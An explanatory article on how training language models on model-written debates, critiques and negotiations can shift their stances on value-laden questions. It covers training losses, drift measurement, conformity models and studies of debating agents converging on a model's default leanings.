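# Value Drift from Training on AI Debates, Critiques and Compromises

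## Deliberation data and what counts as value drift

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it with example answers, comparisons between answers, or scores until it works as an assistant. Human writers and raters used to supply most of the post-training material, but models now supply much of it. Some of the model-supplied material comes from a kind of deliberation, in which several models debate a question, one model criticises and rewrites a draft, or two models bargain until they agree. *Deliberation data* is training data made in any of these ways.

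*Value drift* is a change during training in the positions a model takes on questions that call for a value judgment. Some of it is deliberate, since developers want their models to hold certain values. The concern with deliberation data is unintended *directional drift*, a shift that goes the same way on many prompts and recurs in repeated training runs.

### One prompt, three kinds of data

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" No fact settles this question, unlike one about the current rate of immigration. The training data a developer gets from it depends on the kind of deliberation.

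For a debate, the developer could use the method in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues at Meta, 2025). Three copies of one model each answer alone, then receive the other copies' reasoning and write a new answer. Suppose two of the final answers on immigration favour open gates and one favours closing them. The method treats the majority answers as good examples and the dissenting answer as a bad one. This produces two *preference pairs*, each consisting of the prompt, an answer marked as chosen and an answer marked as rejected.

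Samanta and colleagues built this for mathematics and other reasoning problems, where a majority is some evidence of the correct answer. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025) goes further and checks every debater's answer against an answer key. Immigration policy has no answer key, and a two-to-one vote on it among copies of one model mostly shows what that model tends to write.

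Critique with revision produces a different record. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which the AI company Anthropic developed. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first draft recommends an app. The developers prompt the model to identify what is harmful in the draft, and it writes a critique about privacy and the law. They then prompt it to rewrite the draft, and it refuses the request and gives a reason. On a question about immigration, the draft might be a flat yes, the critique might object that it ignores refugees, and the revision might set out both sides. The training example contains only the prompt and the final revision, so the trained model learns to imitate the revised answer but not the criticism that led to it.

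*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) generates compromises by giving two copies of a model opposing personas, such as one devoted to strict protocol and one to improvisation. On immigration, one persona might protect local wages and the other might seek openings for newcomers. The copies exchange proposals for at most seven turns. After each turn, a *judge model*, a language model that scores or compares answers to produce a training signal, checks whether they have agreed on one concrete plan. If they have, one copy writes up the plan and the judge scores it from 0 to 5. A negotiation without agreement scores zero, however good its arguments. Each training example is a whole dialogue with its score, and training changes the probability of the words in the dialogue but excludes the final write-up.

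### How the data changes the model

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the simplest use of such material. The developer adjusts the model to make the example answer $y$ more probable given the prompt $x$, by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. In the immigration example, $y$ would be the revised answer.

Preference pairs need a rule that connects a comparison to a score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives in this form:

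$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score of an answer, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. A *reward model* learns such scores. Its developer adjusts it until the recorded choices become probable, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when human raters make the comparisons, and *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) when a model makes them. Bai and colleagues used AI feedback in the second stage of their method, where a model picked whichever of two answers better fitted a written principle.

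*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it has become a standard alternative for models whose weights are public. DPO takes as the score of an answer how much more probable that answer has become than it was under a frozen reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula:

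$$\hat{r}(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat{r}(y)$ is the score of the answer $y$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores. Lowering this loss widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, however the answers differ. If the chosen answers are better written and also friendlier to immigration, the loss has no term that separates the style from the politics.

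*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) works on scored attempts. The model produces several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt gets an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose four negotiations over immigration score 4, 4, 4 and 0, where the 0 is for failing to agree. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.73, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and the failure has about −1.73, the strongest signal in the group.

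The choice of method is separate from the choice of data. Samanta and colleagues fed the same debates into SFT, DPO and GRPO.

### A model's value on a topic

Measuring a model's drift requires a number for its earlier position. Bhatia and colleagues start from the *stance* of a single answer, which can be support, neutral or oppose. The stance is toward the topic, so on the topic of immigration, "Yes, we should stop all immigration" counts as oppose even though it begins with "yes".

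The model's value on a topic $T$ is then its average probability of each stance $s$, taken over prompts $x$ about the topic and over the answers $y$ that the model $\theta$ gives:

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,]$$

In practice Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and sampled five answers to every question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned the stance probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. *Drift magnitude* is the difference between two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at times $t$ and $t'$ during training:

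$$M_s(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Here is an invented example with only two questions on immigration.

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the borders? Before training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Close the borders? After training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Extend welfare to newcomers? Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Extend welfare to newcomers? After training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
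| Topic average before | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Topic average after | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Drift magnitude | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The three drift figures sum to zero because the other stances gain whatever probability one stance loses. The model moved toward support by 0.15, but the whole shift came from the question about borders. This is value drift on the topic, but it is weak evidence of directional drift, which would have to appear on most of the questions and again in a second run.

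### Changes that are easy to mistake for directional drift

A model's values can change because its developers intended them to. Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained a model toward an objective they call Collective Agency, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, so higher scores on it are the intended result. A softer line on immigration would be unintended, because it is not part of the objective. Telling intended changes from unintended ones requires a statement of what the developers want. Anthropic says one reason it publishes its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, is to let readers see which behaviours it intends and which it does not.

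Chance also affects measurements of value drift. A model can give different answers to the same question, so Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, begins by comparing two samples from one unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. Training adds more randomness, for instance through the order of the examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers typical of Democrats and of Republicans and measured how far each model sided with one party, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the same training with three random seeds, the typical spread between runs was 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the method.

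Even a real change in a model's answers may have no clear direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two models, one trained to like sports teams from the American South and the other to like teams from the coasts. The researchers expected each model to pick up the politics of its region. Many of the models' political answers changed, but neither model shifted clearly to the left or the right.

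Loss of variety is harder to spot because the average can stay the same. Suppose a model supports immigration in half of its answers to every question and opposes it in the other half, and after training it always supports it on half of the questions and always opposes it on the rest. Drift magnitude is zero for every stance, yet a user who asks any one question now gets only one view. Debate training in the style of Samanta and colleagues aims at this kind of narrowing, since its purpose is to make repeated samples agree. Such agreement is useful in arithmetic, but on a contested question it removes views. If the surviving views lean the same way across questions, directional drift occurs too.

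A model may also simply get worse at answering. Liu and colleagues found that their models, before any post-training, picked the first option listed on at least 94.9% of the survey questions in every set. They reasonably did not treat these answers as opinions, since the models had not yet learned the answer format. The models in the sports experiment became somewhat less coherent and sometimes contradicted themselves, which makes their political answers harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues checked for this with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found no decline.

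### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a developer trains a model on debates and finds an unintended, repeatable shift across many prompts. The developer can't yet attribute the shift to the debates, because it might come from the model that wrote them.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned one of Meta's small, public Llama models on ordinary conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, even though the data contained no debates, critiques or negotiations. If the data had been debates between copies of GPT-3.5, a before-and-after comparison could have shown much the same rise, and a careless reader would have concluded that debating makes models neutral.

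Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy rather than values, but their results give a sense of how large the error can be. They trained a small *student* model on data written or labeled by stronger *teacher* models. The student averaged 23.98% on a set of science and mathematics tests before training and 38.16% after training on debates. Training on the ordinary answers of a single teacher, the best of three, brought it to 35.21%, so about four fifths of the apparent benefit of debate was available without any debate. The remaining three points may not be due to debate alone, because the debate version also drew on three teachers and added a round of preference training.

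The comparison needs a *matched control*, a model trained on data that the same source model produced without the deliberation step. The prompts, amount of data, starting checkpoint and training method all stay the same. For a debate, the control could learn from the answers that the copies wrote before they read one another's. If support for immigration rises by 0.15 in the debate-trained model and by 0.12 in the control, debate accounts for 0.03 of the rise. A gap of that size could be due to chance, judging by the spread between seeds that Liu and colleagues found on a somewhat different score.

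Controls often fall short of this. Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared their negotiation-trained model with one trained on its own, and a judge model preferred the negotiator's handling of conflicts in 68 to 73% of the comparisons it decided. But the negotiator trained on dilemmas and the other model on open-ended questions. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the gain came from the negotiating, the dilemmas or something else in the set-up. Kaplan came closer to the ideal by comparing models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice with models fine-tuned on correct medical advice, so both groups were fine-tuned on the same subject.

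### Where a lean can enter

Deliberation data can become biased during the deliberation itself. In the moral debates of *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models changed their verdicts more often when their instructions gave consensus the same weight as correctness. When the instructions prioritised convincing the opponent, models changed their verdicts less often and fewer debates ended in consensus. The wording of a prompt can therefore change which answers end up in the data. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports on simulated people who talk to each other over many conversations, with no training involved. Few of them changed position by the researchers' criteria (under 2% when GPT-4o played them). Yet the population as a whole shifted in the same direction with every model tested, toward what the World Values Survey calls survival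 values, which prioritise economic and physical security.

The verdict can also introduce value drift. A vote, a written principle or a judge's score determines which text the model will learn from, and any bias in it passes into the labels. In the negotiation experiment, GPT-4o-mini both declared the agreements and scored them. For preference pairs, the important measure is the *value gap*, the difference in stance between the chosen and the rejected answers. If every copy in a debate over immigration ends up in favour, there is no value gap, and a judge that picks the better-written answer will teach the model style.

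The training method can also affect how far a model leans. Liu and colleagues used different methods to train models on the same mixtures of opinion and got different amounts of *amplification*, meaning that the trained model leaned further to one side than its data did. So a model trained on debates with a modest lean may end up with a stronger one.

Repeating the process can compound any value drift that the earlier steps introduce. Samanta and colleagues designed their method so that the trained model can debate again to produce the next dataset. Anthropic has Claude write and rank responses that can be used to train later versions of Claude. In such a loop, a shift of 0.03 per round would be hard to distinguish from noise in a single round, but five such shifts in the same direction would add up to 0.15.

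## How debating copies of a model converge on what it already favours

Debaters can bias deliberation data before any judge scores it. Copies of one model start with the same preferences, and each copy then reads answers that mostly reflect those preferences. How much a slight preference grows depends on how strongly the copies follow one another and how random their answers are. This matters because a developer without an answer key usually trains on whichever answer wins the debate.

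### How a debate becomes training data

Samanta and colleagues trained on the majority's answers and, in mathematics, got about the same accuracy as training on the true answers. Their method also made the copies agree much more often. On a set of grade-school maths problems, three copies of a small Qwen model all agreed 13.4% of the time before training and 43.4% after. The researchers acknowledge that the method might amplify biases the model already has.

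In a second version, they trained on the majority among the copies' first answers, given before any copy had read another's. Using DPO, this raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on competition maths by 3.7 percentage points, while training on the debates raised it by 17.1. This is close to a matched control for debating, but the debate version also put the other copies' reasoning into the training prompts. For the smallest model, training on first answers with GRPO worked about as well as debate.

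In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) used the debate's consensus as a training reward. They prompt each agent to look for errors in its own reasoning, criticise two other agents, and then defend or revise its answer. The debate stops when everyone agrees, or goes to a majority vote after a fixed number of rounds. During GRPO training, a new answer earns 2 points for matching the consensus and up to half a point each for formatting and brevity. The trained model then replaces its predecessor in the debates, and the cycle can repeat. One cycle raised accuracy on a hard maths set by an average of 8.92 percentage points. A second cycle added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

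Zhou and colleagues rely much more on an answer key. Their student, the small open model Mistral-7B, debates GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. Agents with the right answer criticise the others, and agents with a wrong answer reflect on their mistakes. The student first learns to imitate the right answers through SFT. It then trains with DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers that followed the same earlier round. The prompt includes that round's answers and criticism. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also rely on known answers. They give a model two of its own, often conflicting, solutions to a maths problem and reward it only if its next solution is right.

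None of these four projects measured the trained model's values. The tests covered mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. Only the methods of Samanta and colleagues and of Srivastava and colleagues would run unchanged on a question like immigration, and there they would reward agreement with the group. (Debate can also train a model to win over a judge, which needs no answer key but works differently.)

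### What a vote does, and what reading adds

A majority vote amplifies a model's existing preference even if no copy reads another's answer. Suppose a model supports open gates in 60% of its answers, and three copies answer independently. A majority will support open gates in $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 64.8\%$ of votes. If the model supports open gates in 80% of its answers, a majority will support them in 89.6% of votes.

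It is less clear that reading the other answers adds to this. Liu, Chen and colleagues analyse debate with a model from earlier work, in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. The agent increases an answer's tally for each peer who gave it, then draws its next answer with probability proportional to the tallies. If 60% of the copies support open gates in one round, the expected share in the next round is also 60%. The share can rise or fall in a single debate, but the average over many debates does not change.

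The average moves only when agents also judge the arguments for themselves:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{\delta_{t-1}}{S_{t-1} + C}$$

Here $p$ is an agent's probability of giving a particular answer, and $S$ is the total of its tallies. $C$ is the evidence it adds in each round, and $\delta$ is how far its own judgment of the debate favours the answer, beyond what $p$ alone would imply. Liu, Chen and colleagues apply this to the correct answer, and their training aims to make $\delta$ positive, but the algebra would be the same for any answer. If a model tends to find one side's arguments in the immigration debate more convincing, $\delta$ is positive for that side and the group moves toward it.

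### Okawa's equation

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, makes a different assumption about how agents respond to a majority. Okawa starts from the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain how the atoms in a magnet line up. Each agent picks one of two options, +1 (support) or −1 (oppose). The group's position $m$ is the average of those choices, so it runs from −1 (everyone opposes) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (everyone supports). The share in support is $(1+m)/2$.

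Two forces act on each agent. The *initial bias* $h$ is a standing preference for one option, which the model brings from its training. *Conformity* $J$ is the strength with which an agent moves toward the answers of the others, and it multiplies $m$, because a lopsided group pulls harder than a divided one. The total pull toward +1 is $Jm + h$. The *inverse noise* $\beta$ determines how reliably agents follow that pull:

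$$P(+1) = \frac{e^{\beta(Jm+h)}}{e^{\beta(Jm+h)} + e^{-\beta(Jm+h)}}$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, agents choose almost at random. When it is large, even a slight pull decides the matter. Averaging the choices of a large group gives its position in the next round:

$$m(t+1) = \tanh\left[\beta\left(J\,m(t) + h\right)\right]$$

The function tanh is S-shaped. It nearly equals its input when the input is small, and it levels off at −1 and +1.

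The table shows a group that starts evenly split, with a slight bias of $h = 0.05$. The middle column shows how the same agents would answer with conformity switched off, without reading one another.

| Round | β = 0.5, J = 1 | β = 2, J = 0 | β = 2, J = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
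| 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Settles near | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Final split | 52.5 to 47.5 | 55 to 45 | 98 to 2 |

The agents in the two right-hand columns have the same bias and randomness. On their own they split 55 to 45, but when they conform to one another they become nearly unanimous within five rounds.

The threshold is $\beta J = 1$. Near an even split, $\tanh x \approx x$, so each round multiplies the existing imbalance by roughly $\beta J$ and adds $\beta h$. At $\beta J = 0.5$, the existing imbalance halves every round, and the small addition of $\beta h$ is only just enough to keep it from disappearing. At $\beta J = 2$, the imbalance doubles every round until tanh levels off.

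Okawa's equation also differs from the tally model here. A 60% majority gets 60% of the next round's answers on average in the tally model, but 69% in Okawa's equation with $\beta = 2$, $J = 1$ and no bias.

### Small groups can lock in on either side

The equation describes very large groups, but a debate usually has three to ten agents. With three agents, $m$ can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, so a position like 0.05 can only be an average over many debates. Okawa therefore adds a random term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the group's size. It is about 0.03 for a thousand agents, 0.3 for eleven and 0.6 for three. As a result, a small group goes from divided to one-sided gradually as $\beta J$ rises, rather than abruptly as $\beta J$ passes 1, as a large group would, and some of its debates end on the other side.

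The last possibility matters for directional drift. With $\beta = 2$ and $J = 1$, a group that starts below about $m = -0.10$ ends near −0.95, against its own bias. In the example, each agent picks the favoured side with probability 0.55 in the first round, so three agents start with a majority on that side only 57% of the time, and eleven agents 63%. If every debate locked in on its first majority, each debate would look extremely one-sided, but the winners across debates would lean only slightly in one direction, and most of the damage would be loss of variety.

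Strong conformity therefore produces directional drift only if the bias is large enough to determine which side most debates start on and points the same way on many questions. Okawa often plots the absolute value of $m$, which measures how one-sided a group became but not which side won. Those plots are good evidence of lock-in but weaker evidence about direction.

### What Okawa's debates showed

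Okawa first tested the equation on questions without right answers. Copies of a model chose between two symbols, or assigned a task to either Jane or John. In later rounds they saw a list of the other agents' choices, with no arguments, and updated their own. Okawa could strengthen the initial bias by directly raising the probability of one option. The noise came from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words and corresponds to $1/\beta$. At low temperatures, which mean little noise, even weak biases produced near-unanimity in groups of GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

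Unanimity at a low temperature does not by itself demonstrate conformity, though, because $\beta$ multiplies the bias as well as the social pull in the equation. With $h = 0.05$, $\beta = 50$ and no conformity, $m$ is 0.99. Copies of a model at a temperature near zero will mostly give the same answer before they read each other's answers. Movement from one round to the next is stronger evidence of conformity, and Okawa found it in two realistic tasks.

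In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed a way to invest $10,000, read the other proposals and revised their own over seven rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, the initial lean toward American stocks became a consensus within one or two rounds. At 0.8 and 1.4, the groups resisted this lean better. The same pattern held for a lean toward technology stocks. Okawa also reports poorer returns at low temperatures, but measured them over only five weeks, from December 2025 to January 2026, and acknowledges that short-term market movements could have affected the result.

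In the second task, a panel of six copies of GPT-3.5 judged 148 pairs of answers, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. At low temperatures the panel converged on a strong preference for GPT-3.5's answers and agreed less often with human raters. Panels of GPT-4 favoured GPT-4's answers. Using several copies of a model to judge training data may therefore not cancel out their errors, because the copies share a bias and discussion can make them more confident in it.

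Conformity also varied widely between models. Okawa estimated it by fitting the equation to the changes between rounds. DeepSeek-V3 conformed most. The Llama models and the base version of Qwen also conformed, and had little gender bias of their own. The GPT models had negative conformity, meaning their agents tended to move away from the majority. In the equation, this makes a group less one-sided than its members would be alone. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano was among the models that reached near-unanimity at low temperature, so some of that unanimity may come more from the lack of randomness than from social pressure.

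### Raising the temperature and mixing the agents

The equation suggests that a developer can weaken the consensus by raising the temperature, showing each agent fewer of the others' answers, or choosing agents that respond differently. Okawa found that all three worked.

Okawa formed mixed groups from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. Across different strengths of added bias, groups of three identical agents ended between −0.7 and 0.5, while mixed groups stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa had estimated the equation's constants from the identical groups alone, and these constants closely predicted the results for mixed groups. This is the best support for the equation in the experiments, because it was tested on a kind of group it had not been fitted to. Mixing agents of the same model at different temperatures, all 1.3 or above, also reduced bias and improved performance on the investment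 and judging tasks.

Mixing models averages their response curves, so it helps most when their biases differ. If every available model leans toward the same side on immigration, a mixed group will still lean that way. Srivastava and colleagues found that mixed groups beat groups of identical models on reasoning tasks when the members were about equally accurate. When one member was stronger, the group's answer moved toward that member's. This is usually welcome on a maths problem, but if the same thing happened on a political question, the group would mostly adopt its strongest member's politics.

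Raising the temperature can make training less stable. Srivastava and colleagues recommend lowering it from 0.7 to 0.3 over successive training cycles for models of up to 3 billion parameters. At a temperature of 1.0, a small Qwen model changed greatly in the second cycle and lost some of its earlier ability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output probabilities and those of its predecessor was 0.37, compared with 0.19 at a temperature of 0.4 and 0.11 at a temperature of zero. Following this advice would move later debates toward the conditions in which Okawa saw the strongest lock-in. Srivastava and colleagues measured accuracy and Okawa did no training, so neither study shows how the gain in stability would compare with the increase in lock-in on questions of value.

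Rewording the debate prompt may avoid this problem, since it can weaken conformity without changing the temperature. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, agents given an ordinary prompt often abandoned a right answer for a wrong one that another agent had stated confidently. A prompt that required self-criticism and a new reasoning step before any change of answer cut the average rate of such switches on a hard maths set from 0.28 to 0.13.

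### Partisans who drifted toward the default

Okawa's tasks were mostly apolitical. The classic political experiment is an older one, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), in which agents with Republican and Democratic life stories argued about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent was told only "You are an American", and the researchers used its answers to represent the underlying model's lean. Before the debate and after every round of replies, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the ratings out of the conversation so that agents could not copy them.

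Across 40 debates on each topic, the default agent barely moved and the partisans drifted toward it. On every topic except immigration, the default leaned toward the Democratic position, so the Republicans made the larger concessions. The partisans still moved in the same direction when the researchers removed the default agent. Even pairs of Republicans became more moderate as they talked to each other. Human partisans in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme, according to research that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

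The pairs of Republican agents help to separate bias from conformity. If conformity dominates, two agents who start in agreement should keep their views. These agents instead moved toward the model's default, which suggests that the persona in the prompt gradually lost influence to the model's underlying bias.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's political lean by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers from a Republican agent, which had answered 100 political questions 20 times each. When they repeated the debates with the original life stories, the agents converged on different views. All of them, including the Democrat, now rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democratic agent's answers had the opposite effect. The results were averages over three training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to a single random seed.

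This is the most direct evidence that the model's own lean helps determine where its debates end up. It also shows that a small amount of model-written text can shift that lean. The default agent's final rating in the debate about racism was 8.4 before training. SFT on the 2,000 answers reduced it to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many of the model's parameters the researchers trained. Larger reductions came with larger losses on general tests. When the researchers added a round of DPO that preferred Republican answers to Democratic ones, the rating fell to 0.4 with only a small loss of general ability. They chose one-sided data to produce these shifts, whereas debate logs would usually contain a weaker lean.

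### Do newer models still converge?

The models in that experiment are now several generations old, and later results are mixed. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents playing Republicans again shifted more than agents playing Democrats. The researchers infer an underlying Democratic lean and suggest that the training data may explain it. DeepSeek-R1 agents had trouble staying in character and gave similar ratings whatever their assigned politics, so a debate among them would contain less disagreement than their assigned parties would suggest.

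The clearest evidence that reading other agents' answers matters comes from Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They gave three copies of one model 2,400 questions, a third of them about values and moral judgment. In a control condition, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. This separates the effect of communication from that of more time to think. The models were small, recent ones from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

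On questions with a known answer, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less compared with a simple vote on the first answers. It also made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3.1 to 7.4 points relative to the control. In longer debates the three copies came to provide roughly as much independent evidence as one. A formula from Liu, Chen and colleagues gives a sense of what this means. If the correlation between the answers of $N$ agents is $\rho$, the group is worth about

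$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Three agents with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.07. A dataset that records their agreement as three votes overstates how much support the answer has.

Batra and colleagues also found that debaters often settle on a new answer before they have written any reasoning. They interrupted agents right after they had read the other agents' answers and made them choose. Among Qwen agents that later changed their answer, this early choice already matched the new answer in 65.4% of cases, against 22.3% in the control. A training example built from such a turn would contain an argument that looks like the cause of the change but may have come after it. However, the other agents' reasoning had more influence than their answers alone, so Okawa's use of bare lists of choices leaves out an important influence in ordinary debates.

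Larger models seem much harder to move. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested groups of two or three agents on 50 questions about political and social issues. Some groups consisted of one model, others combined three versions of GPT-5.6, and others combined GPT-5.6 with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In every type of group, agents ended on the option they had started with in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that debate does not routinely push current models to one side. There could still be a small directional effect, since the figure measures how often agents changed their choice, not the direction of those changes.

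The low rate of change has at least two possible explanations. These models may conform very little, as the GPT models did in Okawa's estimates, or their initial preferences may be so firm that conformity has little effect. Qian found some support for the second explanation in the models whose probabilities were public. Once an agent had stated a choice, its probability of repeating that choice stayed close to 100%, even after another agent objected.

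The wording of the debates changed more easily than the choices. Agents told to seek common ground expressed strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7 to 96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5 to 19.3% for agents told to test the other position. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B kept the same choice but endorsed its earlier reasoning less strongly, usually moving from complete to qualified agreement. SFT on such debates would teach a model the wording as well as the choice, so a developer who checked only the final choices could miss a shift toward more hedged or more agreeable answers.

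When all the copies agree on a question, the effect of training depends on the method. Suppose three copies debate immigration and all end up supporting it. In the method of Samanta and colleagues, DPO doesn't use that debate, because without a dissenting answer there is no preference pair. SFT still trains the model to imitate all three answers. GRPO compares new attempts with the recorded consensus, so if the model later opposes immigration in one attempt out of eight, training makes that answer less likely. A model whose answers hardly change during debates could therefore still lose its minority answers when a developer trains it on the results.

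## The moral and political directions in which AI debates move

A developer who knows only that debates converge cannot predict which way the data will lean, because the initial bias in Okawa's equation could favour any side. Several groups of researchers have measured which way AI conversations move on moral dilemmas and political questions. They trained no model on these conversations, so their findings describe the data a developer would collect, but not what a model would learn from it.

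### Groups that accept more harm for the greater good

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on dilemmas from moral psychology. In a typical dilemma, somebody does something normally wrong to benefit more people. The model rates how acceptable the act is from 1 to 7, and a higher rating counts as more *utilitarian*, meaning it puts total welfare above moral rules. In the solo condition, a model wrote one argument and gave a rating. In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds with instructions to work toward a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

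The groups were more accepting in *personal* dilemmas, where the harm is direct, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. They showed no significant change in *impersonal* ones, where the harm is indirect, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. The coefficient for personal dilemmas was 0.594, which does not mean 0.594 points on the seven-point scale. Without its adjustments for individual dilemmas, the statistical model is:

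$$\log \frac{P(Y > k)}{P(Y \le k)} = \beta G - \kappa_k$$

Here $Y$ is the rating, $k$ is any point on the scale, and $G$ is 1 for a group and 0 for a model alone. The constant $\kappa_k$ sets the odds that a model alone gives a rating above $k$. Being in a group multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by $e^{0.594}$, or about 1.81. For example, if a model alone rates an act above the neutral midpoint of 4 in 30% of its answers, being in a group raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.78 and the share to 44%.

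All six models moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each model's coefficient to the same hypothetical starting point of 30%.

| Model | Coefficient | Odds multiply by | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 46% |
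| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 | 43% |

It is less clear that the copies influenced one another. The solo models answered once, while the groups reconsidered for six rounds and were told to seek consensus. A control in which agents reconsider without seeing the other answers, like the one Batra and colleagues used, would show how much of the shift comes from the exchange.

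In one sample debate, two copies of a model do seem to encourage each other. They judge a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children or lose both, and their ratings run 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The copies praise each other's reasoning and keep finding grounds for leniency, and neither argues for a lower rating.

Human groups also become more utilitarian. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment with people that traced this to greater sensitivity to consequences, with no loss of respect for moral rules. They gave the models the same kind of questionnaire, which varies whether the most beneficial choice also breaks a rule. Averaged over all six models, the groups changed significantly only where the beneficial action broke no rule, much as human groups do. But GPT-4.1 became more utilitarian only where the beneficial action did break a rule, and Llama 3.3 became more accepting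 even of some choices with the worst outcomes. The resemblance to human groups therefore comes partly from averaging models that changed in different ways.

Another questionnaire measures willingness to harm someone for a good end and equal concern for strangers separately. In five of the six models, groups endorsed such harm more strongly than the model did alone. Keshmirian and colleagues also report an overall increase in concern for strangers, but five of their six estimates for individual models are negative. The evidence for their explanation of the shift is much weaker than the evidence that it occurred.

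A developer who trained on these groups' final answers would be using more permissive judgments than the model gives alone. The solo answers would serve as a matched control, though a study of more ordinary conflicts shows one complication.

### The same models, two different datasets

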